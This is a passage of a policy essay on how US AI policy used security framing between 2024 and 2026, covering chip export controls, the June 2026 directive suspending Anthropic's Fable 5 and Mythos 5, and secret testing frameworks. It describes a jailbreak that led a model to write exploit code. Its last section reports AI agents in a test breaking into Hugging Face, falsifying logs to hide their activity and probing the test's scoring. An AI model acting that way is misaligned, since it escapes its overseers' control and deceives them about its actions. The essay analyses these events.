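| July 2024 | Decision not to restrict open-weight models | Security, as a risk to monitor | Nobody | Nobody new; developers could go on publishing |
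| January 2025 | Diffusion rule on chips and some model weights | Security | Most foreign countries and American exporters | Close allies, in part |
| January 2025 | Repeal of Biden's AI order | Race and economic benefit | Nobody | American frontier developers |
| February 2025 | Vance's speech in Paris | Economic benefit, with a passage on security | Nobody directly | Nobody directly |
| May 2025 | Withdrawal of the diffusion rule, with new guidance on China | Economic benefit and diplomacy; security for the guidance | Companies dealing in Huawei chips or helping train Chinese models | Partner countries and chip sellers |
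| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Race | States with strict AI laws, through federal funding | American developers |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell H200 chips to China | Mostly economic benefit | Nobody new | Nvidia and approved Chinese customers |

The 2022 controls are the clearest case of security framing accompanied by restriction. Gupta and Reddie (2026) explain in *The LLM Mirage* that the Commerce Department wanted to slow China's military modernization, and that it defined the banned chips by their processing power and data-exchange speed. But Abiri cites a report that new restrictions in 2025 would cut the sales of Nvidia, an American company, by $8 billion in a single quarter. So the idea that security framing restricts foreigners and frees domestic companies needs an exception for domestic companies that sell to foreigners.

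The 2024 decision on open-weight models fits neither thesis well. Biden's 2023 order treated the most powerful models as "dual-use," an arms control term for things with both civilian and military uses, and asked the Commerce Department to study models with published weights. In July 2024 one of the department's agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and recommended monitoring the risks. It looked at marginal risk, the danger that open weights add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. For example, restricting a model that only repeats what is in a published textbook would prevent little harm. The security framing put open weights on the agenda, but officials neither restricted them nor removed any existing rule.

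Even the diffusion rule, which Biden's officials issued days before leaving office, did not restrict open models. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* notes that the rule's controls on weights covered certain advanced closed-weight models. The rule also divided countries into three tiers for access to chips. Trusted allies would get easier access, countries of concern would get almost none, and the rest would face caps. According to Kharon, the Biden administration called these measures necessary for national security and foreign policy, while Nvidia publicly opposed them.

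Trump's officials withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to comply. They said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. On the same day, they warned companies about using Huawei's AI chips and about letting American chips train Chinese models. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes the result as more checks to keep technology from adversaries and more freedom to work with other countries. In this announcement, officials gave mostly economic and diplomatic reasons for removing the rule and used security language for the duties they added.

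Vance had divided his speech in much the same way. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and argued against regulation mostly because it would hurt growth, startups and free expression, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). When he turned to foreign adversaries, he promised to safeguard American technology and block their efforts to weaponize AI, as Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris* records. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market R Street Institute, praised the speech as a rejection of precautionary regulation. National security seems central only to the passage on adversaries, though Abiri puts it at the heart of Vance's framing.

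The repeal of Biden's order had another explanation. The White House said the order's requirements were onerous and would threaten American technological leadership, which is race language. But Republicans had already promised the repeal in their July 2024 platform, saying the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The platform's passage on AI didn't mention China.

"Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" is the strongest example of security framing loosening rules on AI, at least judging by its title. In the text reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House tells agencies to revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and to limit some funding to states whose AI rules could make that funding less effective. However, it bases the first instruction on an executive order called "Unleashing Prosperity Through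 Deregulation," which applies to the whole economy. Because the administration was cutting rules everywhere, it would probably have cut some rules on AI even without a rivalry with China.

Trump still used that rivalry as an argument. Ohlhausen, Ferris and colleagues report in *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan* that he said at the launch that AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article or book they train on, because "China's not doing it." The plan itself doesn't directly address copyright, and it wasn't purely deregulatory. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed its support for safety testing and security coordination, though the company still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards.

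### Thresholds that officials can renegotiate

Gupta and Reddie offer a different explanation for the reversals on chips. They think American policy rested on an "LLM Mirage," the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into building it. Computing power is easy to regulate because officials can count chips and inspect shipments, but it's much harder to measure what someone intends to do with a model. For example, Biden's 2023 order justified oversight by citing cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but its legal trigger was training that used more than 10²⁶ operations.

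Gupta and Reddie are more concerned about the lack of a definition behind the number than about the number itself. Officials never settled what counted as turning AI into a weapon, so nobody could say what evidence would justify raising or lowering a threshold. A debate that began with threats could then become a negotiation over sales, jobs and diplomacy, which they call objective drift. When Commerce withdrew the diffusion rule, for example, it described the burden on industry without explaining whether the misuse the rule was meant to prevent had become less likely. In December 2025 the administration approved sales of H200-class chips to selected Chinese customers, with the government taking a share of the revenue.

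They also argue that compute thresholds miss many military uses. Ukraine uses small AI models, with only millions of parameters, on hardware roughly a fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, was built to train models that find radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Such a model could help attack a ship while using far less compute than a frontier chatbot. Chinese companies have also trained leading language models on chips that complied with the export rules.

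Gupta and Reddie want to define AI weaponization by what a system can do or what someone intentionally uses it for, and to update controls based on regular tests of what systems can do. This would make reversals harder to hide, since officials would have to say which test result had changed their minds. It wouldn't necessarily prevent reversals, because a president who wants to sell chips can acknowledge a danger and decide that the money is worth it. The argument about small models is also weaker for the general-purpose models that worry officials most, because a drone's targeting software can't find flaws in banking systems or plan an attack on them. Compute is probably a poor measure of military danger in general but a more useful one for general-purpose models.

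Policy drift can tighten rules on AI or loosen them. When a danger is undefined, officials can lower a threshold as easily as raise it, and the diffusion rule itself extended controls from chips to model weights. Gupta and Reddie show that vague security claims make policy unstable, but not that they make it looser.

### Safety engineering as an alternative

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, is about loosening technical standards, which can happen without repealing any law. In fields such as nuclear power and aviation, engineers have to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers, and some organizations concerned with existential risk, have used the supposed arms race with China to replace the methods for showing this with weaker ones.

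They follow Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped establish the analysis of nuclear risks. In Starr's approach, technical experts estimate how likely an accident is and how many people it would harm, and a democratic society decides how much of that risk to accept. That decision sets a risk threshold, above which someone must act. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths per million people each year, comparable to the risks of everyday life.

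Engineers can then turn an acceptable risk into a requirement for equipment. One scale has four safety integrity levels. At the highest, a protective system such as an emergency shutdown may fail 1 to 10 times for every 100,000 times it is needed. The imaginary AI filter described earlier, which stopped 99.9% of dangerous requests, would fall on the border between the second and third levels.

The developer's evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. Khlaaf and West say that AI companies now use the term for much vaguer claims, such as that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe," without saying what counts as one or how unlikely it must be. They make a similar complaint about general benchmarks. An aircraft regulator certifies a particular design against particular requirements, but a high score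 on puzzles is weak evidence that a model can safely help choose military targets.

This approach could address security agencies' tendency to reject anything short of certainty. If elected officials had set an acceptable failure rate beforehand, a developer would know what to prove, and an intelligence official couldn't refuse a model just because its safeguards might fail once. But failure rates work best for accidents, because attackers adapt. Someone who finds a prompt that defeats a filter can use it a thousand times and share it with others, so a 0.1% failure rate in ordinary tests might mean very little against a determined attacker. General-purpose models also have so many uses that making a separate safety case for each would be slow, though this matters less for military systems with a defined task.

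The history partly supports Khlaaf and West. The United States developed nuclear risk analysis during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so rivalry doesn't have to displace safety standards. But during the Cold War, American weapons plants such as Hanford released large amounts of radioactive material under government secrecy. The standards for civilian power stations didn't protect people near the weapons plants in the same way.

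There is less evidence that arms-race talk has weakened standards for AI. Khlaaf and West point to a Pentagon task force on generative AI that relied on capability evaluations and ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experimentation. They also quote Vance's remark that the future of AI won't be won by "hand-wringing about safety." Neither example compares standards for similar systems before and after the rhetoric changed. They also include talk of existential risk, which is open to question because the Center for AI Safety, which warns of that risk, helped draft California's safety-testing bill. Still, they describe a kind of deregulation that a count of repealed rules would miss, since an agency can keep requiring safety reviews but accept much weaker ones.

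### One strategy or two

Supporters of American policy can reply that restricting exports is consistent with loosening rules on companies at home. A government that wants a larger lead over a rival has reason both to slow the rival and to help its own developers. Abiri cites a January 2025 commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, whose title is a call for the government to "promote and protect" America's advantage. When Commerce withdrew the diffusion rule, Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler similarly promised to share American AI with trusted countries while "keeping the technology out of the hands of our adversaries."

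This reply is logically sound, and it means that loosening rules at home and tightening them abroad aren't evidence against each other. But the strategy requires some rules at home. Anthropic warned that the theft of even one frontier model could significantly harm the whole system of export controls, because the thief would get a model trained on chips it couldn't buy. A government serious about denying AI to China would therefore need companies to guard their models, even if it left them free in other respects.

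Open-weight models are hard to reconcile with export controls, because when an American company publishes a model's weights, Chinese developers can download them too. Lehane argued that open models help the United States anyway, because they encourage other countries to build on American technology. He may be right, but export controls are based on the opposite view, that the spread of American AI is a danger. Officials can promote open models and keep export controls only by deciding which models matter enough to withhold. In 2024 they decided that the evidence didn't yet support withholding any open ones.

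The H200 decision is the hardest evidence for this view to explain. Supporters of chip sales say they keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and deprive Huawei of customers. But in March 2025 Anthropic had asked the government to block even the weaker H20, arguing that the chip was very good at generating text, which is an important part of training current models. If the same strategy can justify both selling China advanced chips and denying them, it doesn't explain much. Nvidia's commercial interest and the government's share of the revenue seem like simpler explanations, although they don't rule out a sincere belief that dependence would help the United States.

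The 2025 loosening also left the government's underlying powers intact, including the export-control law that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026.

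## What did the US government do in 2026 when AI models were treated as cyber weapons?

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A few dozen organizations, including cybersecurity vendors, large technology companies and the US government, got access through a program called Project Glasswing. According to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' commentary, the model reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades.

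No official seems to have ordered this restriction. Anthropic gave up sales because of what it thought the model could do, so access can shrink even when no government frames AI as a security threat. But Anthropic isn't a typical company, because it has warned about dangerous AI for years. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good advertising for the company.

### The June executive order

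On May 5 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST (2026), the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, said that developers often gave testers versions with reduced or no safeguards, and that the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. So a civilian body could already study a model's hacking ability and keep the dangerous details secret.

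The day before, news reports had said that the White House was considering a stronger measure, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes as pre-clearance of new models. Trump chose a weaker one. In the text printed in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), he gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

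- ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model"
- give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it
- work with the government to choose those partners

The 30 days end when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. For example, a company that planned to release a model to partners on September 1 and to the public on October 1 could give the government access in early August, about two months before the public release.

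Trump's order had the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide, after consulting other officials, how much hacking ability makes a model "covered," and it classified the tests behind that decision. NIST was only consulted on the design of the process. This is the order's clearest transfer of authority, because NIST's own testing center had been leading the tests a month earlier.

Trump also specified that this part of the order did not authorize any mandatory license or permit for releasing a model. But another clause preserved every agency's existing legal powers, including the export-control powers that the Commerce Department used ten days later. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that the order frames AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Trump opened the order by refusing to stifle innovation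 with burdensome regulation, thus combining the language of the AI race with that of security.

### The directive of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to organizations that already had Mythos Preview. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for such a model.

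Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The rule applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. According to News Times (2026), which reposted a Bloomberg report, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no basis for the restrictions. According to Mondaq, the deadline was 90 minutes.

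The rule was about foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases.

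The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, who prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried, at least eight, could write the same demonstration.

Administration officials gave a different account, saying that Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaks and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, wouldn't confirm or deny at a House hearing that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a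 phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks.

When a representative asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation itself, Kessler pointed to CAISI. His answer is hard to reconcile with other accounts. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that the tests had little apparent influence on the decision. Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers tested both its original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers already thought so on June 12, the case for the ban did not come from the government's own experts. However, Anthropic's account is the only public evidence of what they thought.

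Lutnick's directive was legally an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export-control bureau can use such a letter to tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a license to export something, without publishing a rule. Kessler told Congress that the bureau also doesn't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that no interagency review had taken place. Six days after the directive, members of Congress were still relying on public accounts and outside experts for the directive's legal basis, according to their letter to the department (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

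### The terms on which access returned

The government restored access in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to its foreign employees and to organizations on an approved list, including their foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that he made no exemptions for Fable 5. So for several days approved organizations could use Mythos 5, but nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5, which had more safeguards. That makes sense if officials trusted the approved organizations more than they trusted the safeguards. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time."

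On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5, which officials had taken off the market, went back on sale worldwide the next day. Officials accepted an imperfect filter, a new classifier Anthropic had trained that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, warn it quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. His wording suggests something broader than a repaired filter, but none of the published terms go beyond testing, information and research.

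Anthropic might have offered many of these commitments anyway, since it had been testing models with the government for nearly two years. It also says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law. Still, it was negotiating with officials who could decide whether it sold its best product, so it's hard to know how voluntary the commitments were.

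### Whether this amounts to licensing

No American law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, but if developers won't release one without the government's approval, the result is de facto licensing. There is evidence of this with OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Mondaq summarizes reports that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a small group of approved organizations. OpenAI seems to have gone along without a legal order, though Axios reports that it called the government's reviews unsustainable.

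In July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was deciding which organizations got new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026) summarizes the report in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* and adds that the companies had previously made these decisions themselves, Anthropic through Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar program called Daybreak. The White House responded that participation is voluntary.

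Both accounts could be true. In the June order, Trump invited developers to choose trusted partners together with the government, so a company that takes part has agreed to share the decision. How much say it keeps depends on whether it can overrule an official who objects to a partner, and the public doesn't know the rules. Anthropic's statements fit the CNBC report fairly well. On June 30, after the license requirement for Mythos 5 had ended, the company said it was still coordinating with the government to give more Glasswing partners access.

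Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward if it didn't volunteer. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models."

"De facto licensing" therefore seems to fairly describe how developers release models with strong hacking abilities and few safeguards. It fits models for the general public less clearly, because Fable 5 went back on sale to everyone, with no list of approved customers. The evidence for both kinds of model comes from only two companies over a few weeks. If a company released a powerful model without asking the government first and faced no penalty, that would be good evidence against the claim.

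Kessler's testimony also complicates the argument over whether security framing tightens or loosens rules, because he used security to argue for fewer written rules while defending a broad power to act without them. When Keith Self, a Republican member, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies rather than fund more enforcement, Kessler answered that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security." Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, had objected to acting without written rules, complaining that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to single companies.

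### Secrecy after the controls ended

The voluntary framework was due at the start of August. On August 3 a White House official told CBS News that it was final but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also wouldn't say who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In September CBS News reported that the administration had still not released it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

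The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the public didn't know which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. There seem to be no reports of its publication up to early December.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, accepts that details of the tests could help attackers, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria that evaluators use. Hiding the exact threshold might stop a company from training a model to score just below it. But Trump's order allows officials to share their assessments with developers, so companies may learn roughly where the threshold is anyway, and secrecy would then mostly keep the definition from everyone else.

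The testing center, CAISI, has also published less. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the new order. If the pause was supposed to last only until the framework existed, it should have ended in August, but that month members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the center had stopped publishing its research.

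By then the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it may have become less independent. On October 12 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff now informally reported to a White House office. Critics worry that this could let officials alter or mute the center's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

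Some of this silence may be due to turnover rather than secrecy. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April, his replacement resigned a few months later, and the center has had no permanent leader since. Such a small office could easily fall behind on its reports as a result.

The center still publishes some work. On October 16 it joined the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in issuing ten recommended practices for companies whose AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes this as the first government effort to give companies such advice. So two security agencies helped give the public useful information. But the center seems to have stopped publishing reports on particular models, which outsiders would need in order to judge whether a restriction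 was justified.

Government testing may also matter less if companies arrange their own. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies in a voluntary White House accord agreed in December to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. But a company can limit what its auditor sees or dismiss the auditor, so private audits are a poor substitute for public test results.

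### How restrictive each step was

The table scores each step on the three measures of restriction set out earlier. Its last column shows whether decisions moved to the White House, to senior officials acting alone, or to the security agencies.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Withheld information | Limited access | Moved authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | No | Yes, by the company's own choice | No |
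| May 5 | Testing agreements with five companies | Partly; some tests can be classified | No | No; a civilian center leads |
| June 2 | Executive Order 14409 | Yes; classified tests and threshold | No; participation is voluntary | Yes; the NSA director sets the threshold |
| June 9 | Reported pause in CAISI's public reports | Yes | No | Partly; officials above the center decide what it publishes |
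| June 12 | Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes; a confidential letter without reasons | Yes; foreign nationals in law, everyone in practice | Yes; the commerce secretary acts without interagency review |
| June 30 | End of the export controls | Partly; some terms are public | Mostly no; Mythos 5 still has selected users | No further change |
| June and July | Limits on GPT-5.6 and reported control of partner lists | Partly; known mainly through the press | Yes, by request | Probably, though the White House disputes it |
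| August | Completion of the framework | Yes; unpublished | Unclear | Unclear |
| October 16 | Guidance on AI agents | No; public | No | No; civilian and security agencies share the work |
| November | Reports of informal White House supervision of the center | Yes; reports on models have stopped | No | Yes, if the reports are right |

Officials clearly withheld information in five of the nine government steps and clearly limited access in two. The binding limits on access ended soonest. The export controls lasted 18 days, while the framework stayed secret for at least two months and probably four. The pause in CAISI's reports had lasted about five months when the Associated Press described it.

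These counts are only a rough guide, because a minor instruction to a small office counts as much as the shutdown of a product with hundreds of millions of users. The difference in duration is probably more informative. When the government cut off Fable 5, customers noticed immediately and Anthropic had strong reasons to fight for its return. Far fewer people notice when a test report doesn't appear, and nobody loses much money. The histories of the encryption and pathogen rules fit this explanation. If it is right, secrecy is likely to last longer than limits on access, whatever officials intended.

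### The danger or the quarrel

The simplest explanation for the government's change of course is that the models could do real damage. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The president was removing rules on AI in 2025, and he still praised deregulation in the opening lines of his June 2026 order. Since officials' general attitude to regulation had changed little while the models had become more capable, the danger probably explains why the government acted in 2026 and not a year earlier.

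It explains the June directive less well. If the problem was that Fable 5 could find those particular flaws, GPT-5.5 was equally dangerous, yet the Commerce Department left GPT-5.5 alone. Officials could answer that the flaws mattered only as a sign of a gap in Fable 5's safeguards. Behind those safeguards were the abilities of Mythos 5, so even a small gap would be more worrying than the same behavior in a weaker model. That argument is reasonable, and Anthropic's comparison with other models doesn't refute it. But Anthropic says nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a range of harmful behavior, and officials published nothing to show that they feared one was close.

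The government had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a possible danger to the government. Mondaq describes the designation as a response to Anthropic's efforts to restrict the use of its technology. The Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes," while Anthropic wanted to rule out fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance. Around the same time, the government proposed contract terms that would let it use all the AI it buys without restriction. Litigation over the designation was still going on in early July.

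In this dispute, officials used a security label to push for fewer limits on AI, at least for military use. Wæver warned that people in power can always try to use securitization to gain control of an issue, and if Mondaq's account is right, the designation is one of the best examples of this in 2026. It also means that the administration wanted both broad access to AI for itself and tighter control over who else could use the most capable models.

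If the quarrel also caused the June directive, one would expect officials to have treated Anthropic worse than companies they had no quarrel with. In one respect they did, because Anthropic got an order backed by criminal penalties while OpenAI got a request. But OpenAI still had to limit its release. The Commerce Department lifted the controls once Anthropic had fixed the reported problem, even though Anthropic hadn't dropped its lawsuit. The department also approved Mythos 5 for selected organizations before it dealt with Fable 5, which would be a strange choice for officials who mainly wanted to punish Anthropic.

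The quarrel could still explain why the directive was so harsh. Officials who already distrusted Anthropic may have been quicker to conclude that it wasn't taking Amazon's warning seriously, and less willing to wait for a fix. But if Anthropic did brush off the warning, that would explain the harshness equally well, and no public document shows which account is right.

### The choice of an export control

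Even if officials acted because of the danger, the security framing may have influenced what they did. They chose an export control, which is much better suited to countering a foreign enemy than to fixing a faulty safeguard. A criminal in Ohio who knew Amazon's jailbreak technique could misuse Fable 5 as easily as one in Moscow, but under Lutnick's letter only the one in Moscow would have needed a license. A Canadian engineer protecting a hospital's network would also have needed one. Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence that covers a small set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to foreign nationals from every country.

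Export-control law doesn't fit well either. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export only if it involves a "release" of the technology. As the Harvard Law Review essay points out, a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its parameters or code. In 2016 the export-control bureau said that potential access to a technology isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

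The Commerce Department could reply that a foreign company might copy the model by collecting enough of its answers, as Anthropic says some have done. But the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though someone could, with effort, reconstruct its original code. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, challenged the directive in court on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide the question, just as they never finally settled whether encryption code was speech.

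Officials may also have chosen an export control simply because they already had that power. Nobody in the government or at the AI companies is legally required to follow CAISI's advice, and the government has no established procedure for recalling an unsafe AI model. An export-control letter, however, can take effect the same evening. This case fits well with Huysmans's observation that tools often exist before the political framing and shape it.

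Deregulation in 2025 may have left officials with even fewer ways to restrict a model, making the 2026 restriction more secret and less predictable. The diffusion rule would have created a formal export category for some model weights, with published criteria, but Trump's officials withdrew it. When they wanted to restrict a model a year later, one of the tools they had left was a confidential letter based on a doubtful reading of the law.

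The security framing seems more visible where officials had a choice. They could have explained the directive publicly without describing the jailbreak. They could have let CAISI set the threshold for dangerous hacking ability, since it already tested models in classified settings. They also could have published the framework and classified only the tests. Each time, they chose more secrecy or gave the decision to a security agency. The NSA's knowledge of hacking is a good reason to give it a role, but it doesn't explain why the framework has to be secret.

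Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, sees the same pattern in the people Trump chose for his new Super Intelligence Force, including the director of national intelligence. Toh told the Associated Press that the administration is pushing to treat model safety as a national-security matter that requires executive discretion and secrecy. He may well be right, but his description doesn't show whether officials keep decisions secret because they think of AI models as weapons, or call the models a security matter because they want to decide without explaining themselves. If the same officials are just as secretive about subjects they don't treat as security matters, the security framing probably explains little of the secrecy about AI.

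## What did warnings of catastrophe and loss of control bring in 2026?

The June controls on Anthropic's models concerned misuse by people. A month later, AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face without being told to, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability in an environment that should have been isolated. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* relays a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and falsified logs to hide their activity. METR, one of the research groups that examined the attack, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

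The attack fits both frames that people tend to conflate, because it was a cyberattack, which officials already treated as a national-security matter, and also a case of AI systems escaping their developer's control.

### What the warnings asked for

In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI could "kill us all in a decade." On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging slower development of AI capabilities. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with him. Altman and Amodei also briefed the UN Security Council on September 23. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" and computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's briefing of Congress added to the pressure during these months.

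According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Altman said OpenAI would match it.

None of Amodei's steps requires secrecy. Placing evaluators inside a company would give outsiders more information about its models, though the public would benefit only if the evaluators could publish some of it. Coordinating the pace of progress could become restrictive if governments enforced it, and it could also protect the leading companies from competitors. But these steps were quite different from classified tests and government-approved customer lists, so if warnings like Amodei's led to secrecy, officials would have had to add it themselves.

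### What the White House did

President Trump rejected the warnings. On September 14 he wrote that strongly implemented regulation would drive the industry's leaders "into oblivion and bankruptcy," and he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax." In securitization theory's terms, the company leaders had made a securitizing move, and the person in their audience with the most power to act had rejected it.

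On September 29 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, the companies agreed to assess risks, check their own models' abilities and behavior, and bring in outside reviewers. The accord is voluntary and seems to have no legal force. Trump described it as the industry regulating itself.

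CNA reports that when officials and companies met on December 3, each company agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety by the end of the year, in addition to hiring its outside auditor. By then the companies would also announce controls to make sure models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." They would have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and would "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

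The control on unexpected access addresses almost exactly what went wrong at Hugging Face, so the accord does respond to the fear of losing control. But it isn't restrictive by any of the three measures used earlier, because it doesn't withhold information, limit who may use a model, or take decisions away from the companies. It's probably the closest Trump came to what Amodei wanted, although an auditor hired by a company is less independent than Amodei's evaluators might be.

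Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force on October 4 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Trump had ordered agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for all AI, so the name doesn't mean the group deals only with machines smarter than people. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) lists three other members, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and says the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

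Critics predict that AI will end up with the intelligence agencies, and an intelligence chief does lead the group, but only two of these six officials come from intelligence or defense. Clayton is also a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and he cited finance as a model because its regulators worked with the industry to develop ways to measure risk. That sounds more like ordinary regulation than emergency powers. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that he also said "the risk of not being first is high," so he seems to share Trump's view of AI as a race.

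So far the Force has mostly commissioned studies. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to recommend what role the federal government should have. At its first meeting it asked the president's science advisers to examine three areas of risk. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) lists these as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and model control and accountability. Only the last is mainly about loss of control. Nothing published in October gave the Force power to enforce the accord.

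The Justice Department set up its own task force on November 5, after months of warnings about machines. Its targets, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), are foreign states and the groups they sponsor, international criminal organizations, and people or companies that commit fraud. The list doesn't include AI agents that attack companies on their own. The focus on human enemies fits Wæver's view that security in the traditional sense is a contest of wills, though a simpler explanation is that prosecutors can only prosecute people and organizations.

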